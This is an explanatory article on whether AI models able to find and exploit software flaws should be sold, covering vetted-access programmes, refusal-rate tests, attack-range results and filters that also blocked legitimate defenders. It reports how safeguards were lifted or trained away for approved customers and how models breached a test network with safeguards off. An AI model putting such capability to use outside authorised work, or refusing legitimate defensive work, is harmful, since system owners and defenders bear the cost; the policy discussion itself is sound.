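# Should AI systems that can break into computers be sold, and under what controls?

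## What AI companies are selling and what it can do

In 2026 the leading AI companies began selling models that find unknown flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. Anthropic announced the first in April, OpenAI followed about a week later, and Google has since joined them. They sell the strongest versions mostly to customers they approve, such as software makers, security firms and banks, who want to find the holes in their own systems before attackers do. The same models would be just as useful to criminals, so people disagree about whether the companies should sell them at all, to whom, and who should decide.

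### Flaws, exploits and patches

Suppose a small company sells a booking program to dental clinics. Patients log in and see their own records at web addresses that end in a number, such as 4112. The programmers made the program check that a visitor has logged in, but forgot to make it check that the record belongs to that visitor, so anyone with an account can type 4113 and read a stranger's record. This mistake is a vulnerability, or flaw, meaning an error in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow. An exploit is code or a method that uses a flaw to gain access or control, such as a script that counts up from 1 and saves every record it finds.

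Until the company learns of the mistake, the flaw is called a zero-day. Once somebody reports it, the programmers add the missing check and release a corrected version, called a patch. The patch protects only the clinics that install it, and some will do so late or never. Meanwhile, an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see which check was missing. Breaking into a clinic that has not updated is called a known-flaw attack.

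Attacks on known flaws do much of the damage. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September, and quoted the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

### Where repair and attack part ways

Someone who wants to fix the booking program and someone who wants to rob it start the same way, by reading the code, guessing that a check is missing, and testing that guess. Professional testers go further and break into a server to learn what an attacker could do with a flaw. Shao (2026) points out in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that criminals use the same methods, so the restrictions AI companies put on their general models also block legitimate security work.

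The two jobs separate later on, though not completely. A programmer can add a missing check without writing an exploit. But defenders also want exploits, at least crude ones, because a team with a long list of suspected bugs has to know which are dangerous, and a working demonstration can prove that a bug is. When Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, received flaw reports from Anthropic's Claude models, its engineers particularly valued the detailed demonstrations of the attack path, the small test cases and the draft patches, according to Skila AI.

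Chaining, which means combining several flaws, is closer to an actual attack than finding a single flaw, because modern software has layers and one flaw rarely gives control of a machine. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a case in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs inside web pages. V8 sometimes skipped a safety check when it converted a value to a whole number, so an undefined value could become an enormous number. If the web page then used that number as a position in a list, V8 could wrongly assume that the position lay within the list, and an attacker could read or overwrite memory that belonged to something else. The attacker would still be confined to a restricted area of memory, the heap sandbox, and would need another flaw to get out. OpenAI's model also found that flaw. Because an attacker needs every flaw in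 the chain, a defender can break it by fixing any one of them. Knowing the full chain mainly helps the defender judge how urgent the repair is.

Legitimate and criminal uses are most clearly separated when the target is a live system, where the difference is whether the owner has given permission. A bank can hire a firm to attack its running network (a penetration test), and the firm's commands may be identical to a thief's. A model given only the request has little basis for telling the two apart, so a seller who wants to serve the firm and refuse the thief has to know something about the customer.

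### The products

What the companies sell differs in how far along this road the model will go.

Anyone can buy a general model with its safeguards on. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests and adds filters, known as system-level safeguards, that block dangerous requests or answers. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra will review code for security and patch it, but won't write even a demonstration exploit. OpenAI warned before the release that the filters might also slow, pause or stop tasks that had nothing to do with security, as Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

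Approved customers can get the same general model with safeguards lifted. OpenAI calls its version Daybreak Blue. According to Shao, Google lets vetted defenders use its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails. Anthropic offers security professionals "reduced blocking classifiers" (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Lifting the filters does not remove the refusals the model learned in training. OpenAI turned off the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model from July, and asked it for a tool to get around the password store on Apple computers and decrypt Chrome's cookies, but the model still refused.

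GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol for exploit work and sells as Daybreak Red, complied. The extra training was meant to increase skill and reduce refusals, and it changed refusals much more. On OpenAI's own set of advanced attack requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, while Sol with its filters lifted completed 2%. The two models were closer in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into exploits and judging how severe new flaws were, while Sol was better at finding flaws and writing them up. Sol also did better at the harder task of building a full attack on V8 within the standard limit on steps.

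Most of the ability is therefore already in the general model, which matters for any rule about sales. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has drawn a similar conclusion from its own tests. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. A company that never trained a model specifically for hacking would still have one that can hack. Security people call a model or setting "cyber-permissive" if it carries out exploit work that the general version refuses or blocks. The term covers both the unfiltered general model and the exploit-trained one.

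The most restricted product is a code-scanning service. The customer submits code and gets back a list of flaws with suggested patches, but never directs the model to attack anything. OpenAI's Aardvark, as Parameter describes it, is one example. Such a service can still enable harm, because much of the world's software is open source and a customer could submit another project's code to get a list of its unfixed flaws.

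The main releases of 2026 came in quick succession:

- 7 April: Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It gave access to eleven partner organisations, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among them, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software. It did not put the model on general sale.
- Mid-April: OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, and pitched it, according to AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity*, as broader access for verified defenders, not a tool for a few big companies.
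- 22 June: OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, along with an updated scanning and patching tool, as OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) sets out.
- 10 August: OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and split its approved customers between Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.
- September: OpenAI said on the 1st that it would soon release GPT-6 Astra to the public, and would keep the most advanced cyber features for a small group.
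- 6 October: Anthropic opened a wider programme with three levels of access, which includes Claude Mythos 5.1.
- 5 November: OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra, to a select group of Daybreak Red customers, with the rest to follow within weeks.

### What the models can do

OpenAI grades the hacking ability of its models under its own Preparedness Framework. According to Parameter's summary of a December 2025 warning from OpenAI, a model rated "High" could help someone create zero-day exploits against protected systems. A model gets the top rating, "Critical", if it can find zero-days of all severities in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, with no human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber High. GPT-6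 Astra was its first model rated Critical, and GPT-6 Cyber has the same rating.

OpenAI's best result on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles with a hidden answer to extract, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% by November, according to its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). Tests have since moved from puzzles to real software.

OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber on two targets that developers and outside researchers have been hardening for years. In one of them, Firefox, its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 14 such flaws in two weeks. Anthropic said this was equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025, which would make 81 about as many as were fixed in that whole year.

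The other target was the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers. The model reproduced 1,724 flaws in it and produced working exploits for 948, according to OpenAI's announcement as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 in July with the same research set-up. Shao reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. The other 360 were already known, and attackers could use exploits for them against servers whose owners are behind with their updates.

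These kernel exploits let someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it. An attacker on the internet would first need a stolen password or another flaw to get in. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test in which the model is given a particular flaw and must produce a working exploit. Its predecessor scored 32.1%. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, reports that Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in tests on real software and hardware, up from 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the "Elite" class above that.

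Taking over a company's network differs from finding flaws in code because the attacker must cross many machines and has no list of bugs to start from. The AI Security Institute tests whether models can do this on simulated networks that it calls ranges. Its earlier range, "The Last Ones", was small and weakly defended, with a planted route of 32 steps. The institute reported that in April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol later completed it in 7 of 10, according to OpenAI.

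The institute then built Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. This time it did not plant a route for attackers. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate account systems for the office, management and research, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on the machines. Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login. The institute gave it only a goal, which was to recover the stored, scrambled password of the research section's chief administrator account.

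GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer general model that OpenAI released in November, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) notes. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Almost anyone can afford these prices, so restricting who uses the models depends on controlling access.

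Several conditions made the test easier than a real break-in. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as internal, so they could skip the outer machines they were supposed to break into first. The institute had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login secrets, because they worked badly in the simulation. The systems also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. These conditions alone cannot explain the result, because Sol attacked the same simulated network and made no progress, but nobody knows how much longer the newer models would have needed without them.

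The range's largest omission was that Zero Energy had no security team and nobody, human or AI, to respond to an alarm. A model could therefore probe for 15 hours without anyone stopping it, while a well-run company would have had many chances to notice. In other ways the range was harder to attack, because it had no real users to trick and none of the old, half-forgotten systems found on most real networks. The institute also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which may be what a seller most needs to know, since its customers are people.

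The AI Security Institute also tested the models with their safeguards disabled. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the results therefore do not describe the public versions. This caveat matters much less for sales to approved customers, because they are buying versions with fewer safeguards.

### What there is to decide

The question is who may buy each of these products, on what terms, and who decides. The terms include identity checks, monitoring of use, and a duty to report any flaws the model finds. The companies now decide most of this themselves. OpenAI defined the Critical rating, gave it to GPT-6 Astra, and then chose to sell a filtered version of the model to the public and a version with fewer limits to a small group.

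Some people want companies to sell cyber-permissive models to almost anyone, arguing that every defender needs them. Others support vetted access, which means selling only to customers who pass checks on their identity, purpose and security. A third group wants governments to choose the buyers, and a fourth wants no sales. People can take different positions on different products, such as supporting scanning services for every hospital but opposing any sale of GPT-6 Cyber. But banning only GPT-6 Cyber would leave GPT-6 Astra on public sale, and Astra took over Zero Energy after the institute switched off the model's safeguards.

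## The case for selling to almost anyone

People who favour wide sale argue that criminals and hostile states will soon have tools this good whatever American companies do, so a seller who turns customers away mostly turns away defenders. The dispute became public in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, when the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably tell them apart from its other users, so it cut off everyone. Within days, nearly 150 security leaders had signed a protest, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

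### What its supporters would allow

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, wants the fewest restrictions. It calls for "open and market-based access" to the best AI security tools, opposes access tiers whether a company or a government sets them, and names no check that a buyer should have to pass. It argues that if a bank and an attacker have the same model, the bank has the advantage, because it can run the model on its own source code and fix holes permanently, while the attacker can use only the holes that are still open. R Street adds that tiers favour large firms, which can afford lawyers and lobbyists to protect their favoured status.

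Drawing on long experience in the security industry, Saxe argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that more zero-days would add little to what attackers can already do. Well before AI, hired testers got into company networks alarmingly often, so attackers were never short of ways in. Defenders, however, lack labour. Saxe hopes companies might one day run a hundred AI agents per human security engineer to find and fix bugs. Because somebody has to invent those systems, Saxe wants the models open to "as wide and as diverse a constituency of defenders as possible", including students and hobbyists. Saxe would still accept locking down a model if the evidence ever supported it.

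The June protest, organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, asked for less. The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* calls the Mythos models "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and its signatories wanted the government to lift its orders on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Fable had safeguards, which the signatories count in its favour, and Anthropic was offering Mythos only to approved organisations. The signatories would also accept regulation if it rested on scientific tests, went through a democratic process, gave companies time to fix problems and went no further than safety required. Their position is compatible with identity checks on buyers of GPT-6 Cyber.

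Supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would go further than selling, because a developer who publishes a model can no longer choose who uses it. More than 270 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argues that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. The signatories concede that nobody can recall a model after its release, and they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". OpenAI signed too, as Willison (2026) points out in *Open letters about AI development*, but it sells its own strongest cyber model only to approved customers, so signing the letter does not imply support for publishing a model like GPT-6 Cyber. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, would limit how people use them. Its *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) recommends that people decide in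 advance what an AI agent may do and approve certain steps themselves.

### The defenders outside

Safeguards also blocked defenders at Hugging Face. In July 2026 AI agents broke into the company's systems and left a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team asked leading commercial models to analyse the log, but the models' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company wrote that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

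Hugging Face added that this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready before an attack. Vetted access would also have met the need if Hugging Face had been approved before the attack.

Most defenders are smaller than Hugging Face, and many maintain open-source software with little or no money. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects that OpenAI's restrictions help companies that can afford compliance contracts, while independent maintainers face attacks from tools they cannot use themselves. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, complains that outsiders cannot check the results either. Two months after Anthropic announced its new cyber capabilities, it had revealed the details of only 27 of the 1,611 entries on its public list of flaws. Some of those details have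 to stay secret until the flaws are fixed.

The experience of Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, both supports and weakens the complaint. In *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) describes signing a contract for Mythos and waiting weeks without getting access. Eventually someone who had the model scanned curl and sent him a report. He did not mind much, because he had little time to explore the model anyway. That first scan found one low-severity problem in curl, which its developers have spent decades making more secure.

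Maintainers also need help after a scan. CNCF (2026), a foundation that supports open-source projects, asked companies to pay for scanning, fund specialists who sort flaw reports, and release expert staff to write fixes. Wide sale would provide the scanning but make sorting reports and writing fixes harder, because more people with good scanners would send more reports to the same few volunteers.

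Independent researchers have a different grievance, since they earn bounties by finding flaws in other companies' software. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, followed 7,237 of them before and after the launch of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave approved firms access to Mythos. Researchers who had previously worked only on those firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch than researchers who had never worked on it. Mosk attributes this to the firms' own teams searching the same code with a better tool. The affected researchers also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other vendors' software, where they did not yet face that competition. Part of the drop may continue an earlier decline, so exclusion seems to have shifted these researchers' work to other software more than it reduced it.

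Whole countries can lose access too. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the June order cut off users in allied countries overnight. RUSI expects developing countries to rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese, as a result, and notes that Huawei already markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. It grants that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access and does not ask for open sale, but it objects that nobody has published the criteria or given those who fail them a way to appeal.

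### What Metasploit can and cannot show

Supporters of wide sale also appeal to history. Saxe recalls that people raised the same fears about Metasploit, a free program that packages ready-made exploits, and argues that defenders gained from it. A Metasploit user picks an exploit, names a target, and chooses what to run once inside. A tester can therefore show a client that an unpatched server is dangerous without writing the attack from scratch. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, summarizes the view of supporters of such tools, who believe the tools also educate defenders and bring newcomers into an industry short of staff.

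Published exploits also help the people who watch networks for intruders. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a system that turns public attack code into rules for detecting the attack. Of the 45 flaws tested, 37 already had a published detection rule. For 33 of those, the attack code had come out first, by a median of 22 days. A defender who can convert the code automatically could therefore have a rule about three weeks sooner, though attackers also have the code during that time.

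Criminals and spies did adopt the free tools. Litvak, then at the security firm Intezer, searched malware for code from 80 free attack projects and found users ranging from ransomware gangs to government agencies. One espionage group, Turla, spent two years using Metasploit for its first step into a network. Litvak explained in The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) that anyone could have been running Metasploit, so a failed attempt revealed nothing about the attacker. The DFIR Report (2023) documented an intruder who probed government services and defence contractors using only free tools. The security firm Recorded Future counted 1,122 servers from which attackers were running Metasploit, according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*.

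These cases show that attackers use the tools, but an attacker without Metasploit might have written or bought something else. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) comes closer to a measure of harm. It covers 25,159 flaws published between 2016 and 2018, and counts how many of them attackers used within a year:

| Flaws | Number | Share exploited within a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25,159 | 3.7% |
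| With published demonstration code | 2,212 | 16.5% |
| With an exploit built into a framework such as Metasploit | 283 | 37.1% |

Flaws with an exploit in a framework still had about seven times the odds of attack after adjustment for the software's maker and the type of flaw. This is only a correlation, since attackers and the people who write framework exploits both choose flaws that are worth attacking. The table also sets a limit on the damage. Attackers used about 105 of the 283 flaws with framework exploits (37.1%), but they used more than 900 flaws in all, so roughly nine in ten of the flaws they used had no framework exploit. Mosk's more recent data are consistent with this. After the Glasswing launch, the number of the firms' flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, while the number that attackers used did not measurably change. The attack counts are small, though,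 so a moderate rise could have gone undetected.

Saxe concludes that the argument that attack tools help defenders "was the correct one" each time. The record supports only the weaker claim that free attack tools did not bring disaster. Litvak found very little evidence for either side, and doubted that the most complete kits, which let an intruder control a machine remotely, did much good.

The comparison with Metasploit also covers only part of what the new models do. Metasploit mostly packages exploits for flaws that are public and usually have a patch, while the new models find zero-days as well. Defenders can download the same Metasploit exploit as attackers and write a detection rule for it, whereas only the customer sees what a model has found. The comparison fits best for GPT-6 Cyber's exploits for known Linux flaws.

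Saxe's other example, fuzzing, is a better precedent for finding unknown flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program vast numbers of malformed inputs until one makes it crash. Both attackers and defenders have used the method for years. But a fuzzer normally stops at the crash. Turning the crash into a working exploit used to take a skilled person, and the new models also do much of that work.

### Three premises and what would defeat them

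The case for wide sale depends on three claims:

1. Attackers will soon get equal tools from somewhere else.
2. Until they do, restrictions slow defenders more than attackers.
3. Sellers and courts can deal with misuse after it happens.

R Street defends the claim about equal tools with an experiment by Aisle, a security start-up. Aisle gave eight cheap open-weight models the code in which Mythos had found a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight detected it. But Aisle had already picked out the relevant code, which is a large part of the job when searching a whole operating system. Writing exploits is harder still. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on a US government test of exploit writing, while GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. A lasting gap on tasks like this would refute the claim, even if small models could spot any flaw in code selected for them.

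The argument that restrictions hurt defenders more is strongest for defenders who write software or respond to break-ins. It is weaker for the dental clinic with the booking program. The clinic is safer if the company that wrote the program has a good model, but it would gain nothing from having its own, because nobody there has time to run it. Similarly, a fix that Microsoft makes with Mythos protects every customer who installs it, including those in countries where nobody can buy Mythos. If most excluded defenders are protected by their suppliers in this way, restriction does them little harm.

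A surge in successful attacks after a wide release would also count against the claim. As evidence for it, Saxe said that no such surge had followed the AI tools already on sale. Britain's cyber agency has since reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, although these exploited known weaknesses.

Supporters of wide sale say least about punishment. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records and close accounts, but a developer that has published an open-weight model can do neither. Turla chose Metasploit because a tool that everyone has does not identify its user. There may also be little time to react, since GPT-6.2 Astra usually took over its test network in less than a day. Punishment is not enough if nobody can trace the attacks or no penalty can repair the damage. It also requires the seller to know who the customer is, so even supporters have a reason to want identity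 checks.

### The value of a short delay

Opponents can accept that equally capable tools are coming and still want defenders to have a few months' head start on repairs. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* describes "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" and asks governments to extend trusted access to more defenders, rather than open sales to everyone. The Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, according to Anthropic figures that Mosk cites. If Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone at the same time, attackers could have searched the same code before any patches existed.

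Supporters of wide sale reply that most organisations would waste the head start. EPSS researchers cite data from almost 300 companies, where the median flaw took 100 days to fix and a quarter of flaws were still open after 392 days. A restricted release could therefore give attackers thousands of patches to learn from while many vulnerable machines remain unpatched.

This makes a delay less valuable, but still useful. The same median means that companies fixed half of their flaws within 100 days, and Mosk cites tests by the AI Security Institute in which leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind American ones at cyber tasks. The earlier in such a gap a patch comes out, the more machines it can reach before attackers catch up. Selling to everyone immediately would give slow organisations no extra time and let attackers start on them sooner.

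## The case for selling only to vetted customers

Supporters of vetted access agree that defenders need these models, but they want sellers to check each customer first, to keep the models away from criminals for as long as possible. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all vet customers for their strongest cyber models.

### Differential access

Policy researchers call the idea behind such sales "differential access". A developer decides who can use a model, and in what form, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Besides turning away bad customers, the developer should seek out the defenders who most need the model and help them use it. A developer that looks only at possible misuse will tend to lock the model away, leaving hospitals and software makers to face attackers who have found similar tools elsewhere.

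The theory describes three approaches, which shade into one another:

- Promote access: sell or publish the model widely, perhaps with subsidies for important defenders. This suits weaker abilities and those that open-weight models already match.
- Manage access: sell to customers who pass checks, and control what each of them can do. Customers whose work protects others, such as software suppliers, come first.
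- Deny by default: give the model to very few defenders and watch them closely. This is for abilities that would give a buyer something like the hacking power of a state. At the extreme, only the developer and governments would use the model.

To choose an approach, the developer first tests what the model can do, including what it could do if a customer added training or tools. It then sets a goal, such as repairing widely used open-source code, and judges possible customers by how many people depend on them and how well they could keep the model secure. A large telephone company might do well on both. A small water utility is vital to its town but may have nobody who can keep a powerful model secure, so a finished product or a specialist firm might serve it better. The dental clinic with the booking program would get no access and would rely on its software supplier.

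The developer can also keep the model to itself and sell the results. It would attack a client's systems on request and report the weaknesses it found, without giving the client control of the model.

### Why the sellers want to check customers

The companies' own argument starts from the weakness of filters. A filter that lets a hospital's security tester work will also let some thieves through, and one strict enough to stop the thieves will also stop the tester. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* conceded that, to the company's knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company therefore blocks most cyber work on its public models but applies fewer blocks to professionals who qualify.

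Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access to a model carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can keep trying to steer the model towards harm. A customer who receives only the model's results, such as a patch or an alert, has far less room to do so. In August the company therefore let its business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5, without letting most of them give the model instructions. Each result includes a severity rating and a suggested fix, and a person must approve every patch.

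Google argues in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) that early access gives trusted defenders an "adaptation window" to strengthen their systems before attackers can exploit the new abilities. OpenAI makes much the same case. This argument justifies temporary restrictions, and it gets weaker as equally capable models reach the open market.

### One application from start to finish

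Suppose the company behind the dental booking program hires a small security firm to attack it, and the firm wants to use Claude for the job. It needs Red Team Access, the middle of Anthropic's three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what happens next:

1. Identity check: the owner of the firm's account submits one application for the whole firm, with its legal name, address and registration number. The owner also needs a passport or similar document, and may have to take a live selfie.
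2. Stated purpose: the owner describes the team's work and how it will use Claude. The firm also needs outside evidence, such as a testing accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a recent contract, report or client reference.
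3. Account security: staff must sign in by a method that a fake login page cannot capture. They must use company accounts on devices the firm controls, and the firm must limit outgoing network traffic and run background checks.
4. Legal attestation: the firm declares that it has these protections and accepts the programme's terms. Anthropic enforces some of them itself. It won't activate a workspace, for instance, until the firm has turned off API keys, the long passwords that let programs use the model. For others, such as background checks, it relies on the firm's declaration.
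5. Approved uses: the firm can add up to 75 people, all from the team it named. The approval covers only its own systems, so it must apply again before it can attack the booking program for its client. Under that second approval, the firm's staff run the model and the client gets only finished work that they have reviewed.
6. Monitoring: Anthropic normally keeps a record of what the firm does with the model. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people review the flags.
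7. Withdrawal: Anthropic can narrow or end the firm's access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed its decisions. An applicant that qualifies for the lower tier can use it while waiting. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

Approved customers still face limits. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at every tier. *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an e-mail Anthropic sent a customer in September under the earlier rules, limited the approval to the uses described in the application. It also kept the default blocks on the servers that attackers use to control hacked machines.

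OpenAI follows a similar sequence and is particularly strict about how individuals log in. They must be adults on a paid plan, and they need a physical security key, a small device that proves their identity at login. Once they turn on the required account protection, they can no longer log in with a password or a texted code, so a thief can't get in with a stolen password.

### How the schemes differ

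| Scheme | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and some other general models, but not on Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on Astra; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real |
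| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised attacks on networks, and exploit writing |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems |
| Google, Fairwind | Organisations, with governments, infrastructure operators and major technology platforms first | Google's cyber models, and a tool that finds and repairs flaws |

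Anthropic offers Mythos at every tier and varies what the filters allow. OpenAI also varies the model. A Daybreak Blue customer can use Astra with its normal safeguards or an older model with fewer refusals. In August, Blue customers could use the unfiltered version of OpenAI's best general model, but unfiltered Astra requires Red. This follows the theory of differential access, in which stronger abilities call for stricter checks. OpenAI says it is working on offering unfiltered Astra to Blue customers.

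Project Glasswing, which preceded Anthropic's tiers, came closer to denying access by default. Anthropic named its launch partners when it announced the model and promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. In October the company merged Glasswing into the new programme and moved existing members to Specialized Access. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, reports that they did not need fresh approval for models they already used. Anthropic therefore admitted some of its least restricted customers before it introduced the current tests for Specialized Access.

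Google launched Fairwind in September with more than 650 partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* promises background checks on each organisation's security history and ethical record. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account managers. Those accepted may use the models for authorised simulated attacks, for malware analysis, and for working out how a program functions without its source code, as long as the purpose is defence or academic research. Google Cloud customers outside the programme can still run the repair tool with public models.

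All three companies restrict how customers pass on access. Google forbids partners to share or sell it. OpenAI lets customers use Daybreak to test someone else's system with explicit permission, but they cannot resell it or build it into a product for outsiders. Such products go through a separate partner programme. Anthropic will consider services in which the applicant's staff operate the model, and defensive products whose users cannot instruct it or see its raw answers, but each service or product needs its own approval.

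The schemes differ more over records. Google makes each partner track its employees' access and use. Anthropic wants to see the activity itself, partly because criminals steal accounts from honest customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) says such thefts are hard to spot without monitoring traffic. But a bank may not want another company to store a list of its unfixed flaws, so Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the records in cloud storage they control. Until that is ready, customers already exempt from data storage can use the programme for internal work without having their data stored. That protects their secrets but leaves investigators with less to examine if somebody misuses an account.

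### What OpenAI's refusal test measures

In the August test, OpenAI asked for help with advanced attack tasks such as chaining exploits, bypassing login checks and gaining more control over a machine than an account allows. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of these requests. OpenAI also tested an older cyber model and the general model with its normal safeguards.

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
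|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public, normal safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The test measures how often a model agrees to help with an attack, so a model could score highly and still write poor exploits. GPT-5.6-Cyber and Sol were much closer in skill than in willingness to help.

For a seller, the most useful comparison is between the two rows for Sol. Removing the outer filters raised its score by only half a percentage point, because its training still led it to refuse. A Blue customer who turned out to be a criminal would still face those refusals when asking for this kind of help. OpenAI deliberately trained most of these refusals away for Red, after security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber still turned down too much of their work. The model would refuse about one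 in twenty requests from a criminal who got into Red, so OpenAI would depend mainly on having checked the customer properly and on noticing the misuse.

The figures cannot show whether OpenAI struck the right balance, because the test did not separate requests by whether their purpose was legitimate. An ideal model would score high for an honest tester and low for a thief, even if both typed the same words.

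Anthropic relies more on filters. Pogorelec describes a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten multi-stage attack challenges. Under the public safeguards, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first message. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. These numbers are not comparable with OpenAI's, because completing a whole attack is much harder than answering one request. Defense Access customers still face substantial blocks, but the blocks are imperfect, since four attempts succeeded even though Anthropic does not intend that tier for attacks on networks.

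### Gatekeepers with products to sell

Many people in the security industry worry about AI companies' power over other businesses. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos. A security company with the best model may find flaws that its rivals miss, so an AI company's decision about access can affect which security companies win customers. Axios added that selective access lets AI companies make money from dangerous abilities while keeping those abilities away from attackers.

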